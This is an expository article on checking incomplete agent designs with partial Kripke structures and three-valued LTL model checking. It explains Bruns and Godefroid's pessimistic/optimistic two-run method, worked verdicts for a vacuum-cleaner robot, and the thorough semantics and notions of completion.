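# Checking Autonomous Agent Designs Before They Are Complete: Partial Kripke Structures and LTL Model Checking

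## Agent designs, temporal properties and unknown values

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system's design meets its requirements. An engineer describes the design as a finite state machine and writes each requirement as a formula of temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time. A program called a model checker then searches the design's possible behaviours for one that breaks the requirement. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) trace the method to the early 1980s, when Clarke and Emerson proposed it in the United States and Queille and Sifakis proposed essentially the same method in France. Makers of hardware and safety-critical software now use it routinely.

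Model checking ordinarily assumes a complete design, but people who build robots and software agents often want to check a design while they are still deciding what the agent should do in some situations. They can mark the undecided facts as unknown and ask which requirements hold or fail whatever they decide later. They usually represent the unfinished design as a partial Kripke structure and often write the requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL).

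A finite state machine is often enough to model the part of a physical agent that makes the choices, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot handles the continuous control of flight, and a separate decision-maker steps in only to pick another destination or respond to a fault. Its choices seldom depend on the exact reading of a sensor, only on whether the reading has passed a threshold, which is either true or false. A proof about such a model covers only the agent's decisions, so engineers still have to study the effects of those decisions by simulation and testing. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), researchers have begun to treat language-model agents in the same way, translating their plans into state machines and LTL formulae.

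### A vacuum-cleaner robot

*Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) illustrates the idea with a design for a small cleaning robot. *TOrPEDO* (Menghi, Rizzi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same robot to present a later version of the researchers' tool for checking unfinished designs.

The design has four states and four atomic propositions, which are basic facts with a truth value in each state. Two are actions: *move* (the robot is travelling to the cleaning site) and *suck* (it is drawing dust). The other two are conditions: *on* (the robot has power) and *reached* (it has arrived at the site). The robot starts in OFF. A question mark stands for an unknown value.

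| State | Situation | move | suck | on | reached | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | shut down | false | false | false | false | OFF, IDLE |
| IDLE | on, not yet travelling | false | false | true | ? | OFF, IDLE, MOVING |
| MOVING | on the way to the site | true | ? | true | ? | MOVING, CLEANING |
| CLEANING | doing its job | ? | true | true | true | CLEANING, IDLE |

The last column lists nine transitions in total. The designer has settled twelve of the sixteen truth values and left four open: whether the suction should run during travel, whether the robot should keep moving while it cleans, whether it can still be in MOVING once it has arrived, and whether it can be idle at the site.

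### Requirements on infinite runs

A run of the design is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows a transition at every step. One run stays in OFF forever. Another goes from OFF to IDLE, MOVING and CLEANING, then back to IDLE and OFF, and repeats this cycle. Runs are infinite because these systems have no natural last step, so every state needs at least one outgoing transition. If an execution does end, the modeller lets its final state repeat.

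LTL describes such runs. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed using temporal logic to reason about programs. LTL adds a few temporal operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (written ∧, ∨, ¬ and →). In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulae, and each operator applies at some position in a run.

| Operator | Holds at a position when |
|---|---|
| next, X φ | φ holds at the following position |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one, starting from now |
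| eventually, F φ | φ holds now or at some later position |
| always, G φ | φ holds now and at every later position |
| weak until, φ W ψ | either φ U ψ holds, or φ holds for ever and ψ need never come |

The only basic temporal operators are "next" and "until" (U). "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", "always φ" (G φ) means that ¬φ never holds, and φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

A design satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first position of every run from every initial state. A design can therefore fail both a formula and its negation. The robot does not satisfy F suck, because it may stay off forever. It also does not satisfy the negation, G ¬suck, because it may go and clean.

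Menghi and her or his fellow designers of such examples could have chosen any requirements; the robot has these four.

| | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | The robot draws dust only if it has reached the cleaning site. | G(suck → reached) |
| φ2 | The robot must be on before it can move. | G((¬move) W on) |
| φ3 | If the robot is on and stationary, it must be drawing dust. | G(((¬move) ∧ on) → suck) |
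| φ4 | The robot must move before it may draw dust. | (¬suck) W (move ∧ (¬suck)) |

Some of the formulae do not match the sentences exactly. φ2 is equivalent to forbidding the robot to move while off, because "always" applies the weak until again at every position. φ4 has no "always" in front, so it applies only before the robot first moves with the suction off. A robot that later cleaned twice without moving in between would still satisfy it. φ3 conflicts with the current design, because in IDLE the robot is on, stationary and not drawing dust.

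### How ordinary model checking works

If the designer fills in all four unknowns, the result is a Kripke structure, which consists of states, transitions, initial states, and a value of true or false for every atomic proposition in every state. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) defines LTL model checking as taking a Kripke structure and a formula and returning either "true" or a run that violates the formula.

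To find a run that violates the requirement, the checker negates the requirement and turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the machine passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi explains in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* why this works. A run is in effect an infinite word whose letters are assignments of truth values to the propositions, and every LTL formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the words satisfying it. The checker then runs the design and the automaton in step and searches the combined machine for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. The design violates the requirement if such a cycle exists and satisfies it otherwise.

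The negation of φ3 is "eventually the robot is on, stationary and not drawing dust". Its automaton needs two states, an initial state and an accepting state that it enters when this condition holds and never leaves. The robot starts in OFF, where the automaton stays in its initial state. When the robot enters IDLE, the automaton moves to its accepting state. Since IDLE has a transition to itself, the combined machine can stay in this pair of states forever. The counterexample is OFF followed by IDLE repeated forever, which is the one Menghi and colleagues report for φ3.

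Every violated LTL formula has a counterexample that consists of a finite lead-in followed by a loop. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) credits this result to Vardi and Wolper. It holds because the combined machine has finitely many states. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must therefore visit one of them twice, and the checker can repeat the part of the run between those two visits forever.

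Some requirements can be refuted without the loop. φ3 is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and the two steps OFF, IDLE already violate it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "whenever the robot is on, it eventually draws dust", or G(on → F suck). The run that idles forever violates this property too, but no finite part of the run proves it, because the robot might still set off at the next step. The model checker NuSMV therefore gives finite counterexamples for safety properties and a prefix with a cycle for liveness properties, as *fbSAT* (2019) describes.

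The search takes time proportional to the size of the design multiplied by a factor exponential in the length of the formula, according to Finkbeiner, Faymonville and Gerke's lecture notes, *Verification*. Formulae are usually short, so engineers can often tolerate the exponential factor. The size of the design is the harder problem. Clarke and colleagues point out that n concurrent processes with m states each may together have mⁿ states, and that an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ, a problem they call state explosion.

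### Partial Kripke structures

Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), introduced partial Kripke structures in response to state explosion, and others later took them up for unfinished designs. In the version that Menghi and colleagues use, a partial Kripke structure is a tuple ⟨S, R, S₀, AP, L⟩. S is the set of states, R the transitions, S₀ the initial states and AP the atomic propositions. The function L gives each proposition in each state one of three values: true, false or unknown. An ordinary Kripke structure is the special case in which L never takes the value unknown. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the symbol ⊥, which means "unknown" in Bruns and Godefroid's work and "false" in that of Menghi and colleagues.)

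A refinement replaces some unknown values with true or false and leaves everything else unchanged. Menghi and colleagues give an example in which the designer sets *reached* to false in IDLE and *move* to true in CLEANING, but leaves the two unknown values in MOVING.

A completion is a refinement with no unknowns left. The robot has four unknowns, so it has 2⁴ = 16 completions on its existing states. Requirement φ1 fails in the four where the robot draws dust in MOVING without having reached the site, and holds in the other twelve. The value of *reached* in IDLE does not affect φ1, because the suction is off there. A designer could check sixteen completions one at a time, but forty unknowns would give about a trillion. Checking the partial design directly avoids this enumeration and returns true, false or unknown for each requirement.

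Revision is much looser than refinement. The designer may add or remove states and transitions, choose other initial states and overturn settled values. The designer may also add atomic propositions but cannot drop any, so that every requirement that made sense for the old design still makes sense for the new one. A proposition that is no longer needed can be set to false everywhere. Every refinement is a revision, but not every revision is a refinement. In the 2018 paper, Menghi and colleagues have the designer satisfy φ3 by changing *move* in IDLE from false to true. This is a revision and not a refinement because it overturns a settled value. The designer may not have intended the robot to move while idle, however.

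### Where unknown values come from

The unknowns in the robot example are decisions the designer has put off. Menghi and colleagues describe a designer who does not yet know whether the robot should perform an action in a state, or whether a condition should be true for the robot to enter that state. Menghi (2023), in *The Independence Day of Witnessing the Correctness of Systems*, lists papers from 2017, 2020 and 2021 that developed this use of unknowns.

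Bruns and Godefroid instead considered complete systems so large that a model checker could explore only some of their states. Their second paper, *Generalized Model Checking* (2000), mentions several ways engineers choose the part to explore: at random, breadth-first, by a rule of thumb such as preferring states in which message queues are filling up, or by ignoring details that seem irrelevant to the requirement.

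The 1999 construction keeps the explored states and adds one state, in which every proposition is unknown, to represent all the others. Each transition that the search did not follow leads to this added state, whose only outgoing transition is a self-loop. Bruns and Godefroid showed, for a basic modal logic, that any true or false verdict on this partial structure also holds for the full system. The 2000 paper extended the framework to a richer logic that includes LTL.

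This use needs a wider notion of completion. One state here stands for a region of any size, and filling in its values once would turn that region into a single state where nothing ever changes. Bruns and Godefroid therefore also accept structures with different states as completions, provided that these match the partial structure transition for transition and agree with its settled values. In the robot design, an idle robot that has just finished cleaning is at the site, but one just switched on may not be. The wider definition allows a completion with two copies of IDLE, one with *reached* true and one with *reached* false. Under the narrower definition, which Menghi and colleagues use, the designer must pick one value for IDLE or revise the design.

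Unknowns also arise when a tool simplifies program code, a process called abstraction. Godefroid and Jagadeesan, in *Automatic Abstraction Using Generalized Model Checking*, treat abstraction as a second reason why an analyst may know only part of a state space. One method, predicate abstraction, replaces the program's variables with the truth values of a few chosen statements about them. Suppose the statement is "x is greater than 0" and the program subtracts 1 from x. If the statement was true before, it may or may not be true afterwards, and the abstraction no longer contains the value of x needed to tell. Godefroid and Piterman (2008), in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, start from three-valued abstractions that tools may produce in this way. A finer abstraction, or a look at the code itself, would supply the missing value without anyone having to make a decision.

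### Undecided, nondeterministic and unobserved

An unknown value is different from nondeterminism, which means that a state has more than one possible next state. From IDLE, for example, the robot may switch off, stay idle or set out. The finished robot will be able to do all three, so these are not three candidate designs, and each of the sixteen completions contains all three transitions.

Refsdal, Runde and Stølen make the same distinction for sequence diagrams in *Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability in Sequence Diagrams* (2006). The specification of a cash machine may let the implementer choose whether the card comes back before or after the money. A program that simulates a coin flip must be able to produce both heads and tails, so an implementation that drops one of them is incorrect. One specification can contain both kinds of freedom. If a die replaces the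 coin, with odd numbers for heads and even numbers for tails, a loaded die that shows only 1 and 6 is still a correct implementation, because both heads and tails remain possible.

The verdict depends on whether a value is modelled as unknown or as free to vary. Suppose the designer replaced MOVING with four ordinary states, one for each combination of *suck* and *reached*, and let the robot enter any of them. A model checker would find the run in which the robot draws dust before it arrives, and φ1 would be false. With two unknown values in a single MOVING state, φ1 is unknown, because the designer can still avoid the bad combination. The opposite mistake, marking as unknown something that users or surroundings will vary, is more dangerous because the designer can later choose the value that satisfies the property, and so remove from the model a failure that the real robot will meet.

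Partial Kripke structures allow unknown values only for propositions, so they cannot directly express uncertainty about whether a transition should exist. Modal transition systems can express it, and a simple translation converts them into partial Kripke structures.

A fact that the agent cannot observe is different from a value that the design leaves undecided. A finished robot with a poor sensor may be at the site without detecting it. The design is complete and *reached* has a definite value at that moment, but the robot lacks the information. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers agents that observe only part of their environment. Each path in its model records the state of the environment and the internal states of the agents, and the requirements refer to the environment, so a fact has a value whether or not an agent can observe it.

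To reason about what the robot believes, a designer can add a proposition such as *believes_reached* alongside *reached*. The formula G(suck → believes_reached) then concerns the robot's decision, while φ1 concerns the outcome. Fisher and colleagues focus mainly on the decision. They want to verify that an agent never knowingly chooses an unsafe option, and they accept that it may still do so unknowingly, since no model of the real world is exact. This problem also affects the robot's unknown values for *reached*. The designer can simply choose a value for *suck* in MOVING, but setting *reached* to false there commits the builders to a robot that leaves MOVING the moment it arrives, and whether the real robot does so depends on its sensor.

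## How a partial design is checked in two ordinary runs

To check a partial design, a model checker needs a rule for evaluating a formula when some of its propositions are unknown. Bruns and Godefroid took theirs from Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, in which the third value means "unknown whether true or false". In their 2000 paper, they showed that engineers can apply this rule by making two altered copies of the design, running an ordinary model checker on each, and combining the answers.

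### Three-valued semantics

Kleene's rules rank the values in the order false < ? < true. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. So true ∧ ? is ?, but false ∧ ? is false, because one false part makes a conjunction false whatever the other part is. Negation swaps true and false and leaves ? unchanged. When nothing is unknown, the rules match ordinary logic.

The temporal operators follow the same pattern. "Always" is in effect an "and" over infinitely many positions, and "eventually" is an "or" over them.

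| Formula | Value at position i of a run |
|---|---|
| proposition p | the value of p in the state at position i |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with true and false exchanged |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| X φ | the value of φ at position i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over all j ≥ i, of min(φ at i, …, φ at j − 1, ψ at j) |
| F φ | the largest value of φ at any position from i onwards |
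| G φ | the smallest value of φ at any position from i onwards |

The clause for "until" is the only complicated one. The formula "φ until ψ" requires ψ to hold at some position j and φ to hold at every position before j. Each possible j is therefore assigned the smallest of the value of ψ at j and the values of φ before j, and the formula takes the largest value assigned to any j.

Bruns and Godefroid give an example with three positions:

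| Position | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | ? |
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | ? | true |

The candidate at position 0 has the value ?, the one at position 1 is false, and the one at position 2 is min(true, true, true), which is true. So φ U ψ is true at position 0, even though ψ is unknown there. The unknown value of φ at position 2 doesn't affect the result, because φ only has to hold until ψ does. If φ were unknown at position 1, every candidate from position 2 onwards would include that unknown value, and the formula could be at most ?.

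A requirement is true for a whole design if it is true on every run from every initial state, false if it is false on at least one of those runs, and unknown otherwise.

For the vacuum-cleaner robot, property φ1 is G(*suck* → *reached*), where the implication is shorthand for ¬*suck* ∨ *reached*. The implication is true in OFF and IDLE, where the suction is off, and in CLEANING, where the robot has reached the site. In MOVING, both *suck* and *reached* are unknown, so its value is max(?, ?) = ?. φ1 is therefore ? on every run that enters MOVING and true on every other run. Its value on the design is the smallest value over all runs, so φ1 is unknown.

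The rules compute each formula's value from the values of its parts and ignore any connection between those parts, so they give ? for some formulae when a definite answer is possible.

### Truth and information

The order false < ? < true is the truth ordering. The information ordering ranks the values by how much has been settled. It places ? below both true and false, but ranks neither of those above the other, since a settled "no" is as informative as a settled "yes". When a designer changes a value from ? to false, it moves down in the truth ordering and up in the information ordering.

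The ordering false < ? < true is the truth ordering. Menghi and colleagues use it that way to compute minima and maxima, but they call it the "information ordering". Godefroid and Piterman give the truth and information orderings separate names.

"And" and "or" preserve both orderings. If one input rises, the result rises or stays the same. Negation also preserves the information ordering, because settling the value of φ settles the value of ¬φ. A true or false verdict therefore remains correct when the designer fills in more values. But negation reverses the truth ordering, since ¬φ becomes less true as φ becomes more true, so the two-run method has to remove negations first.

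### From one partial design to two ordinary ones

Setting every unknown value to true in one copy of the robot's design and to false in another can miss a violation, as requirement φ1 shows. If all unknown values become true, the robot draws dust in MOVING but has also reached the site, so φ1 holds. If they all become false, the robot has not reached the site but is not drawing dust either, so φ1 holds again. The robot violates φ1 when *suck* is true and *reached* is false, and neither copy contains that combination.

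A value that helps one part of a requirement may hurt another. In φ1, the unfavourable value for *reached* is false, but the unfavourable value for *suck* is true, because *suck* appears under a negation. Bruns and Godefroid solve this by giving each negated proposition its own name. The method has five steps.

1. Add a complementary proposition for each original one. The robot gets *not_move*, *not_suck*, *not_on* and *not_reached*. Each has the opposite value to its partner, and is unknown wherever its partner is unknown. In IDLE, for example, *not_suck* is true, *not_on* is false, and *reached* and *not_reached* are both unknown.
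2. Rewrite the requirement so that it contains no negations. Push each negation inward until it stands directly in front of a proposition, then replace ¬*suck* with *not_suck*, and so on. On the way inward, a negation turns "and" into "or" and "always" into "eventually", and vice versa, and it passes through "next" unchanged. It turns φ U ψ into (¬φ) R (¬ψ), where R is the operator "release". The formula α R β requires β to hold up to and including the first position where α holds, or for ever if α never does.
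3. Build two ordinary structures from the enlarged design. In the pessimistic structure, every unknown value becomes false, for both members of a pair. In the optimistic structure, every unknown value becomes true, again for both members.
4. Run an ordinary model checker on each structure with the rewritten requirement.
5. Combine the answers. If the pessimistic structure satisfies the requirement, the verdict is true. If the optimistic structure violates it, the verdict is false. In the remaining case, where the pessimistic structure violates the requirement and the optimistic one satisfies it, the verdict is unknown.

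For φ1, step 2 gives G(not_suck ∨ reached). In the pessimistic structure, *not_suck* and *reached* are both false in MOVING, so the checker finds a violation. In the optimistic structure, both are true there and the requirement holds. The verdict is therefore unknown, which matches the direct calculation.

Neither structure describes a robot that anyone could build. In the pessimistic MOVING state, the robot is neither drawing dust nor not drawing dust, and in the optimistic one it is doing both. The two structures are therefore not among the robot's sixteen completions. Bruns and Godefroid call them "extreme" completions, but they are completions only in the sense that they have no unknown values.

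The method works because a three-valued question splits into two yes-or-no questions, whether the value is true and whether it is not false. A minimum is true exactly when all its members are true, and not false exactly when all its members are not false. A maximum follows the same rules with "at least one" in place of "all". The answer to each question for a whole formula therefore depends only on the answers to the same question for its parts. In the pessimistic structure, a proposition holds exactly where its original value was true, and in the optimistic structure, exactly where its original value was not false. The two runs then extend these answers from the propositions to the requirement. A negation would mix the two questions, because ¬φ is true exactly when φ is false.

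In their 1999 paper, Bruns and Godefroid used the same idea in a checker for CTL, a temporal logic that can also state that a run with a given property exists. Their algorithm runs both checks in a single search and returns the pessimistic answer followed by the optimistic one. The pair (false, false) means false, (false, true) means unknown, and (true, true) means true. The pair (true, false) cannot occur, because a requirement that holds on the pessimistic reading also holds on the optimistic one. In their 2000 paper, they turned this into a general reduction that also covers LTL and lets existing tools run the checks.

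The work on the robot uses a different formula from the one in this account. In their 2018 and 2021 papers, Menghi and colleagues negate the requirement, push negations inward, and look for a run that satisfies the result. For φ1, this gives F(suck ∧ not_reached). Replacing unknown values with true then makes a violation easier to find, so the structure with all unknowns true becomes the unfavourable one for the requirement.

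The printed theorem omits this exchange. It gives the verdict true if no run satisfies the negated formula in the structure where unknowns are false, and the verdict false if some run satisfies it in the structure where unknowns are true. For φ1 both conditions hold, because in MOVING *suck* and *not_reached* are both false in the first structure and both true in the second, so the theorem gives both verdicts. The two structures must be swapped for the theorem to be correct. The slip does not affect the verdicts that Menghi and colleagues report for the robot, which agree with those from Bruns and Godefroid's version.

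### The robot's four verdicts

The table shows the results of the two runs for each requirement. The last column gives the number of the robot's sixteen completions that satisfy the requirement.

| | Rewritten requirement | Pessimistic run | Optimistic run | Verdict | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | G(not_suck ∨ reached) | violated | satisfied | ? | 12 |
| φ2 | G(not_move W on) | satisfied | satisfied | true | 16 |
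| φ3 | G(move ∨ not_on ∨ suck) | violated | violated | false | 0 |
| φ4 | not_suck W (move ∧ not_suck) | violated | satisfied | ? | 8 |

φ2 amounts to a ban on moving while off, and the robot is off only in OFF, where it is stationary. The designer has not decided whether the robot moves while cleaning, but this makes no difference to φ2 because the robot is on in CLEANING. The pessimistic run alone establishes the verdict.

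φ3 fails in IDLE, as the counterexample given earlier shows. The designer has settled all three of the values involved, and the optimistic structure changes only unknown values, so it has the same violation. Here the optimistic run alone is enough.

φ4 requires *suck* to stay false until the robot reaches a state in which it is moving with the suction off, if it ever does. A robot that never leaves OFF and IDLE satisfies the requirement, because it never draws dust. Any other run enters MOVING before CLEANING, so its fate depends on *suck* in MOVING. In the pessimistic structure *not_suck* is false there. The robot has then stopped meeting the left side of the weak until before the right side has come true, and the requirement fails. In the optimistic structure *not_suck* is true in MOVING, *move* is true as well, and the right side holds on arrival.

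Counting the completions confirms these verdicts. Two of the four unknowns, *reached* in IDLE and *move* in CLEANING, affect none of the requirements. The other two, *suck* and *reached* in MOVING, have four combinations of values, each of which occurs in four completions.

| *suck* in MOVING | *reached* in MOVING | φ1 | φ4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | holds | holds |
| false | true | holds | holds |
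| true | false | fails | fails |
| true | true | holds | fails |

φ1 holds in three of the four rows, which gives the twelve completions counted earlier, and φ4 in two rows, or eight completions. Every completion satisfies φ2 and none satisfies φ3. For this robot, then, "unknown" means what a designer would hope: some ways of finishing the design satisfy the requirement and others violate it.

The designer can also see that *suck* in MOVING is the value to settle first. If it becomes false, φ1 and φ4 both become true, although three values are still unknown. Menghi and colleagues point out the result for φ1. If *suck* becomes true instead, φ4 becomes false and φ1 stays unknown until the designer also settles *reached*. The refinement described earlier, which leaves both values in MOVING open, changes none of the four verdicts.

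In *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models*, Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues (2017) work through a medical example. Their design describes part of a device that eye specialists use to measure young patients' depth perception. The original model was complete, but for the example the researchers made the propositions that record the patient's level unknown in two states. The requirement is that whenever the patient has made an error, the patient must be certified or at the first level, either at that point or later.

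The pessimistic run produced a counterexample that ends in one of the two uncertain states and stays there forever. The optimistic run found no violation. The verdict was therefore "maybe", since the answer depends on whether the patient counts as being at the first level in those two states. Because the researchers chose the unknowns, the example illustrates the procedure but does not show how often designers meet such cases in practice.

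### Why true and false verdicts last

Completions can be counted under the narrow definition, which requires them to keep the states of the partial design. The wider definition allows a completion to split a state into several copies, so even the robot has infinitely many completions. Bruns and Godefroid compare all these structures using a relation called the completeness preorder, written ≼.

For a state s of one structure and a state s′ of another, s ≼ s′ means that s′ is at least as complete as s. It requires three things:

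- Every proposition has a value in s′ that is equal to its value in s or above it in the information ordering. A value may change from unknown to true or false, but a settled value must stay the same.
- For every transition from s to a state t, there is a transition from s′ to some t′ with t ≼ t′.
- For every transition from s′ to a state t′, there is a transition from s to some t with t ≼ t′.

The definition is circular, so Bruns and Godefroid take ≼ to be the largest relation that meets these conditions. One structure is at least as complete as another if their initial states are related by ≼.

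Any refinement of the robot passes the test, since each state matches itself. The version with two copies of IDLE mentioned earlier also passes, provided both copies keep transitions to OFF, to an idle state and to MOVING. The relation is a preorder rather than an ordinary ordering because two structures can each be at least as complete as the other without being equivalent. Bruns and Godefroid give a small example of this.

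The main result is that if the verdict on a partial design is true, every completion satisfies the requirement, and if it is false, every completion violates it. Only a ? verdict can change to true or false as the design becomes more complete.

Godefroid and Piterman give a short proof for LTL that requires a match only between runs, not between all the transitions along the way. When a run of the partial design matches a run of a completion, the completed run has the same settled values at every position and possibly some more. The value of an LTL formula on a run is computed using only minima, maxima and negations, all of which preserve the information ordering. A formula that is true or false on the partial run therefore has the same value on the matching completed run.

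A true or false verdict on the partial design also holds for the completion, because the runs of the two designs match in both directions. If the verdict is true, the requirement is true on every run of the partial design. Every run of the completion matches one of these runs, so the requirement is true on it too. If the verdict is false, the requirement is false on some run of the partial design. That run has a match in the completion, so the completion also violates the requirement. For the robot, the matching run for φ3 is OFF followed by IDLE for ever, and no choice of the four unknown values can remove it.

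To be sure that a verdict still holds, the designer must keep the transitions and settled values unchanged. Adding a transition could create a run that violates a property previously found true, and deleting one could remove the run that made a property false. Changing a settled value can also change a verdict, as when the earlier revision of *move* in IDLE turns φ3 from false to true.

Godefroid and Piterman also prove the converse. If every LTL formula has at least as informative a value on one structure as on another, the runs of the two structures must match in the way the proof requires. If some run had no match, they show how to write a formula that distinguishes the structures, using the settled values along the beginning of that run. Matching runs is therefore both necessary and sufficient for LTL. The completeness preorder is stricter because it also matches the choices available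 at each step.

### What the check costs

The number of unknown values hardly affects the amount of computation. A design with forty unknowns needs at most two runs, the same as a design with four. One run is often enough. Menghi and colleagues start with the optimistic structure and stop if it violates the requirement, so their algorithm settles φ3 in one run. An engineer who expects the requirement to hold could start with the pessimistic structure instead.

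The preparation also takes little computation. Godefroid notes in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* that building the two structures takes time linear in the size of the design, and rewriting the requirement takes time linear in its length. The complementary propositions double the number of truth values but add no states or transitions. Menghi and colleagues measure the size of a design by adding up its truth values, transitions and initial states. By that measure, the robot's design grows from 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 to 32 + 9 + 1 = 42.

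The two runs also use the same rewritten requirement, so the checker can reuse the Büchi automaton it built for the first. The total running time is therefore of the same order as for ordinary LTL model checking, linear in the size of the design and exponential in the length of the requirement. State explosion is just as serious as in ordinary model checking. Godefroid lists both the two-valued and the three-valued problem as PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula, which means that they can be solved with memory polynomial in that length and are at least as hard as any other problem with such a memory bound.

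*3vLTL* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2023) also presents a tool that builds three-valued reasoning directly into the automata. The tool takes an LTL formula and one of the three truth values and produces a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the formula has that value. In the standard construction, each state of the automaton is a set of subformulae, and for every subformula the set must contain either it or its negation. In the three-valued construction, a set may contain neither, which represents an unknown value.

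For the formula X a, this gives nine possible sets, because *a* can be present, negated or absent, and so can X a. The automaton for "unknown" starts in one of the three sets that contain neither X a nor its negation. The automata for "true" and "false" have the same states and transitions and differ only in where they start.

This approach needs no complementary propositions or altered copies of the design, but it does not reduce the number of searches in the worst case, because a checker would look for a run on which the requirement is false and, if there is none, for a run on which it is unknown. The size of the automata is still exponential in the length of the formula, and in the experiments of Belardinelli and colleagues, the computing resources the tool needed grew exponentially with the number of operators. They did not compare the tool with others, so their results do not show whether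 it is faster than two ordinary runs. The two-run method has a practical advantage because it works with established model checkers such as NuSMV, which Menghi and colleagues run on both structures.

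## When the answer "unknown" could have been sharper

Kleene's rules evaluate each part of a formula separately, so the three-valued semantics can return unknown for a requirement even when every completion gives the same answer.

Bruns and Godefroid give a very small example. A design has one state with a transition to itself, and the proposition p is unknown (?) in that state. The formula p ∨ ¬p therefore has the value max(?, ?) = ?. But p must be true or false in a finished design, so every completion satisfies the formula.

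Nobody would write p ∨ ¬p as a requirement, because it holds in every design, but the same thing happens with formulas that a design can violate. If a second proposition q is true in the state, then q ∧ (p ∨ ¬p) is also unknown, although every completion satisfies it. A design in which q is false would violate it.

### A requirement that no completion satisfies

Godefroid and Piterman use a program with two integer variables, x and y, and a function f whose code is unknown. The program sets x to 1 and y to 0, then simultaneously sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), and finally resets x to 1 and y to 0. An abstraction that records only whether each variable is odd has three states.

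| State | x is odd | y is odd | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | true | false | s1 |
| s1 | false | ? | s2 |
| s2 | true | false | s2 |

In s1, x is even because it is twice an integer, but y may be odd or even depending on f.

The requirement is that y is odd at some point, and that at every point x is odd or y is even. With *qx* for "x is odd" and *qy* for "y is odd", this is F qy ∧ G(qx ∨ ¬qy). The first half is unknown because s1 is the only state where y might be odd. The second half is unknown because x is even in s1, so whether qx ∨ ¬qy holds there depends on y. Both halves are unknown, so the whole formula is min(?, ?) = ?.

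No function f can make the program satisfy the formula. If y is odd in s1, the second half fails there, and if y is even in s1, then y is never odd and the first half fails. The two-run method misses this because its optimistic structure makes y both odd and not odd in s1, which satisfies both halves.

The verdict also depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. If G(qx ∨ ¬qy) holds, y can be odd only where x is odd, so F(qx ∧ qy) ∧ G(qx ∨ ¬qy) is equivalent to the original formula in ordinary logic. But qx ∧ qy is false in every state, since x is even in s1 and y is even in the other two. The three-valued verdict on the new formula is therefore false, which is correct.

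### The thorough semantics

Bruns and Godefroid proposed a second rule, the thorough semantics, to remove these unnecessary unknowns. It defines the verdict directly in terms of completions:

- true, if every completion satisfies the requirement
- false, if every completion violates it
- unknown, if some completion satisfies it and another violates it

When the three-valued semantics gives the answer true or false, that answer holds for every completion, so the two rules can differ only when the answer is "unknown".

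Generalized model checking decides whether some completion of a partial design satisfies a formula. Two such checks determine the thorough verdict. The verdict is false if no completion satisfies the requirement, true if no completion violates it, and unknown if some completions satisfy it and others violate it.

Godefroid and Piterman first write the second question as "does some completion satisfy ¬φ?", which works for logics whose formulas describe a single state. In LTL, however, a design can fail both a formula and its negation. For example, no completion satisfies the negation of φ1, the requirement that the robot draws dust only at the site, because every completion includes the run that stays in OFF for ever, where the robot never draws dust. The first version of the question would therefore give φ1 the verdict true, although four of the sixteen completions violate it. The correct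 version asks whether some completion has a run that violates φ. Godefroid and Jagadeesan had already given this version, and Godefroid and Piterman use it later in their paper.

Generalized model checking includes two older problems as special cases. If the design has no unknown values, there is nothing to complete and the problem is ordinary model checking. If the design is a single looping state in which everything is unknown, every Kripke structure is a completion under Bruns and Godefroid's wide definition. The problem is then satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any system could meet the formula.

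### Three notions of completion

The thorough verdict depends on what counts as a completion, and researchers have used at least three definitions. Menghi and colleagues only fill in the labels on a fixed graph. The completeness preorder also allows a completion to split a state into copies with different values. The linear preorder, which Bruns and Godefroid suggested and Godefroid and Piterman worked out, compares only the runs of the two designs.

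| Notion | An unknown value may depend on |
|---|---|
| label-filling | the current state |
| completeness preorder | the current state and the steps that led to it |
| linear preorder | the whole run, including steps still to come |

The formula G p ∨ G ¬p, "always p, or always not p", separates label-filling from the completeness preorder. The earlier design with one looping state, where p is unknown, has two label-fillings. In one, p holds forever, and in the other, ¬p holds forever, so both satisfy the formula and the thorough verdict is true.

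The completeness preorder lets the designer unroll the loop into two states that lead to each other, one with p true and one with p false. Each state matches the original, because it fills in the unknown value of p and its only transition leads to another copy of the original. On the resulting run, p alternates between true and false, which violates both halves of the formula. The two label-fillings are still allowed and satisfy the formula, so the thorough verdict is now unknown.

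Godefroid and Piterman show that the other two notions differ, using the formula (p ∧ X p) ∨ (¬p ∧ X ¬p), which requires p to have the same value now and at the next step. In their design, p is unknown in the initial state. One transition leads to a state where p stays true forever, and another to a state where p stays false forever. Whichever initial value the designer gives p, one of the two runs violates the formula, so no completion under the completeness preorder satisfies it. Under the linear preorder, the designer may complete each run separately, making p initially true on the run where it stays true and initially false on the other, so every run satisfies the formula.

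Every label-filling is a completion under the completeness preorder, and every completion under that preorder is also one under the linear preorder. Using a wider notion of completion can therefore change a true or false verdict to unknown, but it cannot reverse the verdict.

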